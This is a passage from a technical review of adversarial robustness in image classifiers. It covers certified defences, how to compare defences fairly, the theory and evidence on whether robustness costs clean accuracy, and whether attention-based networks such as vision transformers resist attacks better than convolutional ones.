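Randomised smoothing is the best-known defence of that kind. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ₂ length below R can change the result:

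$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, the guaranteed radius is 0.41. No attack can break this guarantee, because it follows mathematically from the noise. In practice, p is an estimate from thousands of noisy copies of the image, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty, and each prediction is slow.

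Raising the noise level σ has a similar effect to raising the training budget. It increases the radius for a given p but lowers clean accuracy, because the noisy copies are harder to classify. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image requires a radius of 1.74. With σ = 1, where the noise's standard deviation equals the whole range of pixel values, p would have to be about 0.96.

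Other methods compute a robustness guarantee directly from the network's weights. RobustBench lists a five-layer convolutional network from 2020 that was trained this way, with 44.73% clean accuracy and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 points below the true robust accuracy. But an ordinary WideResNet has 50 points more clean accuracy, and the convolutional network's small size explains some of that gap.

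### How to compare two defences

Networks should be compared at the same perturbation budget. Several RobustBench entries, including the original TRADES network, used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255, which makes little difference. Comparing a CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 with an ImageNet result at 4/255 is a much bigger mistake.

The attack also has to be equally effective against both networks. MeanSparse, a modified WideResNet-94-16, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than RobustBench's leader, but a stronger attack tailored to its extra component reduces this to 73.10%. For another entry, with a differential-equation layer, the best known attack reduces robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. Croce and colleagues welcome results from such adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

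Training data is harder to match. Wang, Ye and colleagues mention a convention against using additional data when comparing adversarial training methods. RobustBench's column for extra data doesn't count generated images, so the top-ranked model's 300 million appear only in a note.

The choice of test images can also affect measured robust accuracy. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for Swin-L on their 1,000 images, while Croce and colleagues report 59.56% for the same network on a larger sample. With 1,000 images, chance alone can easily move the figure by 3 points either way.

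Even when all of this matches, one pair of accuracies per method may not show which method is better. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of an ordinary and a robust classifier, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, while the WideResNet-94-16 has 93.68% and 73.71%. MixedNUTS labels more images correctly if fewer than about 27% of them are under attack, and the WideResNet does if the share is higher. Merging the two accuracies into a single score, which *VanillaBench* argues against, requires an assumption about that share.

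The remedy is to vary each method's balancing setting, such as β, and compare the resulting accuracy–robustness curves. At a given robust accuracy, the method with higher clean accuracy is better. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how much robustness the user needs.

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, ViT-B/2's lead over a WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of generated images and epochs depends on the transformer's β. At β = 3, the transformer leads by 1.10 points in clean accuracy and 0.62 in robust accuracy. At β = 5, the value that earlier work recommended for WideResNets, it leads by only 0.14 and 0.29 points. At β = 6, the robust accuracies are equal and the WideResNet has slightly higher clean accuracy. The transformer has a third as many parameters, so matching the WideResNet is still an achievement. But Wu and colleagues give no results for the WideResNet-70-16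 at lower values of β, where it might also gain clean accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the transformer's lead is due to its architecture.

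## Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

The robust networks in the previous section all had lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary ones, which could have two causes. An attacker may always be able to corrupt some of the information that helps identify an image's class. A robust classifier would then have to ignore that information, and no training method could prevent the lower clean accuracy. Alternatively, an accurate and robust classifier may exist, but current methods may fail to learn it from the images they have. In that case, more data or better training could close the gap.

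### A task where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which the first explanation is provably true. There are two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each "image" is a list of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

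The first number is a strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time when p = 0.95. The others are weak features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Their mean η is slightly above zero for one class and slightly below it for the other.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 3/√d, or 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

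Suppose an attacker may change every number by 0.06, which is twice η. Shifting all the weak features against the label moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of the average falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

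A cleverer combination of features can't escape this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which the strong feature reaches.

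The 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature indicates +1 while the weak features indicate −1. Without an attack, nearly all such inputs belong to class −1, and they make up about 5% of that class. Under attack, 95% of the inputs in class +1 look like this. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so each point of clean accuracy it gains by relying on the weak features lowers its robust accuracy by 19 points.

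The theorem covers every possible classifier, so unlimited training data wouldn't remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. But the conflict depends on the numbers in the construction, including the attacker's budget. There would be no conflict if the strong feature always matched the label. With a budget of 0.01, the attacker could only reduce the weak features' mean to 0.02, and their average would still have 97.7% robust accuracy, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

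Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive features, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to features below a certain strength. Adding weaker features to ordinary training raised clean accuracy and reduced robustness. These results fit the construction, but they come from linear classifiers of digits and may not carry over to deep networks trained on photographs.

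### Fragile but predictive features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) provide most of the evidence on photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that standard image collections are full of non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the class well, but people can't interpret them and a small perturbation can change them.

One of their experiments used perturbed photographs with labels that look wrong to a person:

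1. Choose a random target class for each training photograph, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. Perturb the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
3. Label it with the target class, even though it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs.

Because the targets are random, the visible animal gives no information about the new label. The new network still learned to classify ordinary photographs, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues also constructed images intended to keep only the robust features, and ordinary training on them produced a network with some robustness.

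If ordinary networks get part of their clean accuracy from such patterns, a robust network has less information to use. But some adversarial examples may have another cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Removing a blind spot needn't lower clean accuracy, since blind spots don't help classify ordinary images.

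*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. But the argument for a trade-off requires only that the patterns raise clean accuracy, which they can do even if they help only with classification.

### Do the classes lie too close together?

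Robustness would have to reduce accuracy if images of different classes were so similar that a small perturbation could turn one into the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this by searching for the closest pairs of images with different labels. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε cannot turn two images more than 2ε apart into the same input.

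| Images | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, and its budget here is about a third of the usual 4/255. Its classes would still be separated at 4/255, because twice that budget is about 0.031, which is less than the distance between them.

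Yang and colleagues then proved that separation guarantees an accurate and robust classifier. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the closest image:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \ \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all images in class i. An attacked CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its original. If the measured separation of 0.212 held for all possible images, the attacked image would be at least 0.181 from every image of another class, so the classifier would still choose correctly.

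The proof doesn't provide a way to find this classifier, because the classifier requires the set of *all* dog photographs, including those not yet taken. If a program used only the training images, a new photograph of a dog might be closest to a training photograph of a cat. The program would then label the dog "cat" and might still do so after a small perturbation, which would make it robust at that point but wrong.

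Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They objected that Tsipras and colleagues' classes aren't separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normally distributed features can take any value. This is true of the full distribution, but a finite sample from it would easily pass the test in the table. With 10,000 weak features, two images from different classes differ by more than 2 in about 16% of those features by chance. Even among billions of pairs, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 2 in at least one feature, while 2ε is only 0.12. Separation between images in a dataset therefore can't rule out the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described. Yang and colleagues also note that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

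Human vision is better evidence. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that people classify many kinds of images accurately and aren't affected by small perturbations, so high robust accuracy must be possible. But Tsipras and colleagues note that machines are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision shows that a classifier can be robust at human accuracy, but not whether one can be robust at the accuracy of the best ordinary networks.

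*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also proves that an accurate, robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn in practice. In its construction, the sign of the last number in each input always gives the label, so learning an accurate classifier is easy. But a small perturbation can flip that sign, so a robust classifier has to use the other numbers. These identify a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each corner. With 50 such numbers there are about 10¹⁵ corners, and because the rule is arbitrary, learning the labels of a million corners doesn't help predict the rest. Photographs are much more regular, so the practical question is how many a network needs to learn to classify them robustly.

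### The cost of learning from too few images

Adversarially trained networks do very well on their training images. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, one such network labelled 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. The corresponding figures for an ordinary network were 100% and 93.81%. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. Training had found a solution that was accurate and fairly robust on the training images but generalised poorly.

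In experiments with ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues showed that many images near a decision boundary need little perturbation. They suggest that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy because it builds a protected region around each training image. This can leave a fragmented boundary between the regions, and new images may fall on the wrong side of it.

Methods that reduce overfitting help a little. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, robust accuracy rose from 54.37% to 62.41% and clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%. But for Mądry's form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. None of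 these CIFAR-10 networks came close to the clean accuracy of the normally trained network.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that extra training examples with correct labels can make a model worse, even when a perfect solution exists. In a simplified version of their example, a model predicts a number by multiplying two inputs by weights and adding the results. The correct weights are 1 and 0, so the second input is irrelevant. When several pairs of weights fit the data, training picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares.

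At first, the training data contain no information about either weight, so training sets both to 0. Then an extra example arrives in which both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 1. The weights 1 and 0 would fit, but 0.5 and 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares, so training chooses those. The first weight is now closer to the truth and the second is further away. The average squared error on new data is

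$$\lambda_1(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda_2\,\theta_2^2$$

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the learned weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of the two inputs, which are uncorrelated. If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the extra example raises the error from 1 to 2.75. A second extra example, with inputs 1 and −1 and the correct answer 1, leaves 1 and 0 as the only weights that fit, and the error falls to zero. The cost came from having too few examples to determine both weights.

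Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, too, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew. They then tested robust self-training, a method from earlier work that also uses unlabelled images. A network trained in the ordinary way first labels the extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both sets. In an artificial problem from their earlier *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), the method had removed most of the gap in clean accuracy.

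With 500,000 extra images, the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 were as follows. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
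| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised clean and robust accuracy for both defences. They also helped the ordinary network slightly, so the fair comparison is between networks that used them. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training does not reduce clean accuracy in a simplified linear problem with unlimited unlabelled data.

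Tsipras and colleagues had seen an apparently opposite effect on MNIST, where adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they used few training images and lowered it when they used more. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, offers a way to reconcile the two results. The loss of clean accuracy can first grow with more data and then shrink to zero when perturbations are small, but it remains even with infinite data when they are large enough to change the true class.

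If more data narrows the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks, that is good evidence that limited data causes part of the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap would close completely. Even with millions of generated images, the robust networks in the previous section had lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary ones.

The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to resist rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Training on the worst of ten random changes to each image raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Adding unlabelled images raised these figures further, to 75.1% and 95.8%. An attacker who can only rotate and shift an image controls three numbers, rather than the 3,072 pixel values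 of a CIFAR-10 image, and so can't target thousands of weak features separately.

### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Two training methods that use pixel perturbations improve clean accuracy on ImageNet, which at first seems to be evidence against a trade-off. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, AdvProp, which trains a convolutional network on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, with separate batch normalisation layers for each kind. Batch normalisation rescales features using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Xie and colleagues suspected that these statistics differ between clean and perturbed images, and that sharing them lowers clean accuracy. Both kinds of images share all other layers, and the network uses only the clean normalisation layers at test time.

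AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Its separate batch-normalization layers for clean and adversarial images mattered most on ResNets. Training ResNet-50 on both kinds of image without the separate layers lowered its clean accuracy by 3.2 points from 76.7%, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 points. For ResNet-200, training without the separate layers lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8 points.

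Xie and colleagues didn't report accuracy under attack, but they did test clean images using the normalisation layers trained on perturbed images. With these layers, EfficientNet-B7 reached 83.3% accuracy, 1.2 points below the ordinary network. The gain in clean accuracy therefore appears only with the layers trained on clean images.

Other researchers later attacked AdvProp networks and found modest robustness. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020), a PGD attack succeeded on 71.8% of images for the AdvProp version of EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in the series, compared with 88.0% for the ordinary version. The paper calls this a "free lunch" because the AdvProp version was also more accurate on clean images. *RoBIC* (2021), a robustness benchmark, found that fooling an AdvProp network took perturbations about 1.8 times as large as fooling its ordinary counterpart.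 In the same benchmark, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gained much more robustness but lost a lot of clean accuracy.

These tests didn't use AutoAttack or the usual ImageNet budget, but they suggest that AdvProp's robust accuracy at that budget is probably very low. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, the perturbations against the AdvProp version had an average ℓ₂ length of 112. If that is in colour levels from 0 to 255, for images of 224 by 224 pixels, it corresponds to about 0.3 levels per pixel value. The usual budget allows 4 levels for every value.

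For the other method, designed for vision transformers, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, perturbed images at three scales at once: blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, blocks of 16 by 16, and single pixels. The perturbation can shift a large block by up to 120 colour levels, but all the pixels in the block shift together, much as in a change of brightness. Single pixels can shift independently by only 6 levels. These limits allow large changes to the image while keeping the object recognisable.

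Training on both clean images and images with pyramid-structured adversarial perturbations raised the clean accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 79.92% to 81.71%. Ordinary adversarial pixel perturbations raised it to 80.42%, and random pyramid-structured perturbations raised it to 80.06%, so the gain depended on both the pyramid structure and the adversarial attack. It also seems to depend on the rest of the training set-up. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) measured a gain of only 0.62 points from the original method in one of its set-ups. Its less compute-intensive version, which learns shared perturbations instead of new ones for each image, gained 1.97 points in that set-up but at most 0.44 with different augmentation and a stronger baseline.

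Herrmann and colleagues' network also improved on blurred, stylised and otherwise unusual images. But they did not report its accuracy under a standard adversarial attack, and they state that neither their work nor AdvProp is concerned with adversarial robustness. Both methods use adversarial examples as data augmentation. A gain in clean accuracy does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues' theorem unless robust accuracy is also high, because the theorem allows 99% clean accuracy as long as robust accuracy is no more than 19%.

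### What attention could change

In Tsipras and colleagues' construction, the attention mechanism that best resists attacks would put all its weight on the strong feature. Its clean accuracy would be 95%, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. Doing better on clean images requires giving the weak features some weight.

The effect of different weightings is easy to calculate for the example with 10,000 weak features. Let the classifier add the sign of the strong feature to m times the average of the weak features, scaled so that this average is typically +1 or −1 on clean images. A value of m = 1 then gives the two sources equal influence:

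| Influence of the weak features, m | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.7 | 95.5% | 85.6% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 1.4 | 99.0% | 18.6% |
| weak features only | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Changing the weights moves the classifier along the accuracy–robustness curve without improving the curve. Attention can also compute different weights for each image, but that doesn't improve the curve either, because the theorem applies to every classifier.

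The limit of 95% comes from having only one strong feature. With three such features, each independently correct 95% of the time, a majority vote would be right 99.3% of the time. Attention could therefore help if it found robust features that the classifier would otherwise miss. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that clean and robust error can both be small in a simplified transformer, but in its artificial data one patch always indicates the correct class. That corresponds to p = 1, where the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe between accuracy and robustness disappears.

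In photographs, the effect of attention also depends on where the fragile features are. Concentrating on the object would remove fragile features in the background, which might improve robustness but would lose whatever clean accuracy they provided. Fragile features on the object would remain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a classifier could attend to exactly the right region and still be easy to fool.

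Attention can help more if robust training lowers clean accuracy because data is limited. In the two-input example, the error rose to 2.75 because training divided the weight between the relevant input and the irrelevant one. If an attention mechanism had already excluded the irrelevant input, the first extra example would have set the remaining weight to 1 and reduced the error to zero. A classifier that correctly ignores irrelevant parts of an image might need fewer training images to become both accurate and robust.

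## Is a classifier with attention harder to attack than one without?

At the usual perturbation budgets, a classifier trained only on clean images has a robust accuracy of about zero, whether or not it contains attention. Differences between such classifiers appear only at much smaller budgets or under weak attacks. Researchers have to train networks adversarially before comparing them at the usual budgets, and these comparisons give different answers from comparisons of classifiers trained only on clean images.

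### Adding CBAM to a ResNet

The most direct test is to add an attention module to a network and leave the rest alone. Agrawal and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 and CBAM, which weighs both channels and positions. They trained both networks on clean images only and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.05 and PGD at a budget of 0.2. The table shows the share of test images that each network labelled correctly:

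| Images | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 83.03% | 13.57% | 0.02% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | with CBAM | 80.40% | 0.37% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 77.20% | 13.40% | 0.17% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | with CBAM | 75.69% | 19.29% | 12.60% | 2.84% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-50 | 89.89% | 42.42% | 4.32% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | with CBAM | 92.73% | 17.59% | 0% | 0% |

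The PGD budget allows each pixel value to shift by up to 51 of 255 colour levels (0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale), more than six times the usual 8. However, each step moved a pixel value by only 0.01, so an attack that starts from the original image can use at most a quarter of the budget in five steps and needs all 20 steps to reach the limit.

CBAM made the network easier to attack on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and harder to attack on CIFAR-100. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may explain the difference, since CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and the other two have ten. But only one dataset had 100 classes, so something else about CIFAR-100 could also explain the result.

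Gradient masking may explain part of CBAM's advantage on CIFAR-100. Agrawal and colleagues also attacked the networks with FGSM examples built on a third network, VGG-16. At a budget of 0.05, these examples reduced the CBAM network's accuracy to 15.74%, while examples built with its own gradients reduced it only to 19.29%. An attack without access to a network's internals should not do better than one with access. The plain ResNet-50 followed the expected pattern, with 16.23% accuracy under the VGG-16 examples and 13.40% under its own. Another possible sign of masking is that, at a budget of 0.2, a single FGSM step left the CBAM network with 1.39% accuracy, less than the 2.84% left after 20 steps of PGD.

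### Vision transformers at very small budgets

Several groups have claimed that vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, took ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained and published, and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. These are some of their results:

| Network | Type of attention | Clean | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.003 |
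|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-S/16 | self-attention | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | self-attention | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | self-attention | 84.0% | 27.7% | 0.9% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | self-attention | 80.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| Swin-S | self-attention in windows | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | channel weights | 75.7% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | none | 73.8% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
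| ConvNeXt-S | none | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | none | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% |

The plain vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, did much better than the convolutional networks at a budget of 0.001, but that is only about a quarter of one colour level. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round the perturbation away, so an attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers directly to the network. At 0.01, or about two and a half levels, no network in the table had any robust accuracy.

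Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also concluded that transformers are more robust. They attacked 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy did not affect the comparison. However, their plain transformers were pretrained on a larger image collection before ImageNet, while their convolutional networks were not.

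Attention doesn't explain Shao and colleagues' robustness ranking well. MLP-Mixer has no attention, since it combines patches using learned weights that are the same for every image, yet it was more robust than T2T-ViT-14 and Swin-S, which both use attention. Swin-S was also less robust than ResNet50-32x4d. Shao and colleagues credit channel attention for the relatively high robust accuracy of SE-ResNet-50, but they compared it with networks that other people had trained separately. Agrawal and colleagues trained their own pairs of networks and found that attention reduced robustness on two of three datasets.

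The choice of attack also changes the ranking. At a budget of 0.001, Swin-S had 40.0% accuracy under 40-step PGD and SE-ResNet-50 had 35.4%. Under AutoAttack, Swin-S fell to 7.9% and SE-ResNet-50 to 21.6%, so testing with PGD alone would have wrongly suggested that Swin-S was more robust.

Shao and colleagues also found that adding modules in front of a transformer could raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. Their best evidence comes from two ViT-B/16 networks pre-trained on the same large collection, one given raw image patches and the other given features from a ResNet. The ResNet features raised clean accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered robust accuracy at 0.001 by 12.1 points. T2T-ViT-14, which repeatedly merges neighbouring patches before its main transformer blocks, scored 35.2 points lower than ViT-S/16 on robust accuracy. That comparison is weaker because T2T-ViT-14 has fewer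 than half as many parameters and was not pre-trained.

Their explanation is that these modules help the network learn edges, lines and other fine detail. This detail helps identify the class, but a small perturbation can change it, much like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. On this account, a transformer without the modules is more robust to tiny perturbations partly because it uses less fine detail, which also makes it somewhat less accurate on clean images.

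Shao and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, whose guarantees don't depend on how well an attack searches. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the images and placed a denoising network in front of each classifier. At an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S/16, 29.2% for SE-ResNet-50 and 26.8% for ResNet-50. But ViT-S/16 was already more accurate on denoised images, at 64.8% compared with 47.8% for ResNet-50. Shao and colleagues found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNet, so differences between the denoisers may explain part of the gap in guaranteed accuracy.

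### The same transformer with different training

Shao and colleagues deliberately kept each network's original training, because a single recipe for all of them could favour some designs. As a result, their comparisons between architectures also include differences in training, which can be very large. They tested four versions of a transformer with 12 layers, patches of 16 by 16 pixels and about 87 million parameters:

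| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, budget 0.001 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeiT-B, on ImageNet only | 81.3% | 20.4% |
| DeiT-B with distillation | 81.8% | 42.7% |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on 14 million images | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware minimisation | 76.7% | 59.8% |

In this kind of distillation, the transformer also learns from the outputs of a trained convolutional network. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if they change slightly. All four versions have the same design, apart from an extra token in the distilled one, yet their robust accuracies range from 20.4% to 59.8%. DeiT-B with its standard training is slightly less robust than SE-ResNet-50.

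Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to remove such differences by training DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (about 25 million) on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. Their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S had 22.1% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. This 4.3-point gap is much smaller than those in Shao and colleagues' tests. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, both networks had 0% robust accuracy.

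### After adversarial training

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using a single attack step per batch to save computation. DeiT-S at first seemed to lead by a wide margin, until they changed one component of the ResNet:

| Network | Activation function | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
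| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

An activation function is an operation that a network applies to each number between its layers. ReLU, the usual choice in a ResNet, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU has a similar shape, but its slope changes gradually. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which ReLU's abrupt change in slope weakened adversarial training. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised the ResNet's robust accuracy by 9.1 points, which closed the gap without self-attention.

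The two training recipes still differed. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser and strong augmentation (random changes to the training images), while ResNet-50 used an older optimiser and simpler training. Bai and colleagues tried to swap these settings, but AdamW made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse, and strong augmentation made it unstable. DeiT-S trained successfully with the ResNet's recipe, but its accuracy fell to 59.9% on clean images and 31.9% under 100-step PGD.

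The transformer's training recipe also needed adjustment. With full-strength augmentation from the start, DeiT-S had only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. When Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, this rose to about 44%. Training both networks with the same recipe could therefore make either look much worse. Their result shows that a ResNet with a suitable recipe can match a transformer of similar size, but the transformer might still have an advantage under an untried recipe.

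Shao and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With TRADES, ViT-B/4, a transformer with 4-by-4-pixel patches, reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 49.2% under AutoAttack, while WideResNet-34-10 reached 81.6% and 49.3%. The transformer was thus 3.4 points more accurate on clean images and about equally robust. Attention would have to provide this kind of benefit to reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. But the transformer had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which probably helped. All the networks also trained for only 20 epochs, far fewer than the strongest recipes use, and the ranking might change with longer training.

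The later ImageNet results for Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L fit Bai and colleagues' findings better, because Swin-L, the network with self-attention, led by only about one point.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

An attack that mostly changes fine detail will do more damage to a network that relies on fine detail. Shao and colleagues tested this with PGD perturbations at a budget of 0.01. They removed either the high frequencies (patterns that change over a few pixels, such as fine texture) or the low frequencies (gradual changes across the image) from each perturbation, then added the rest to the image.

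With only the high frequencies of the PGD perturbations left, ViT-B/16 had 33.4% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d had 3.3%. With only the low frequencies left, they had 55.8% and 59.0%. The transformer was therefore more robust only to fine patterns. However, PGD optimised each perturbation before it was filtered, which doesn't produce the most damaging low-frequency perturbation.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built an attack that changes the frequencies directly. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. The attacked image is

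$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big\{ M \otimes \delta_{\text{mag}} \cdot e^{\,j(\phi + \delta_{\text{phase}})} \Big\} + \delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

where M and φ are the original magnitudes and phases, j is the square root of −1, ⊗ multiplies matching entries, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The attacker can change the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels. (A final step keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.) Kim and colleagues used one kind of change at a time and searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network, adjusting the balance between the size of the change and the loss:

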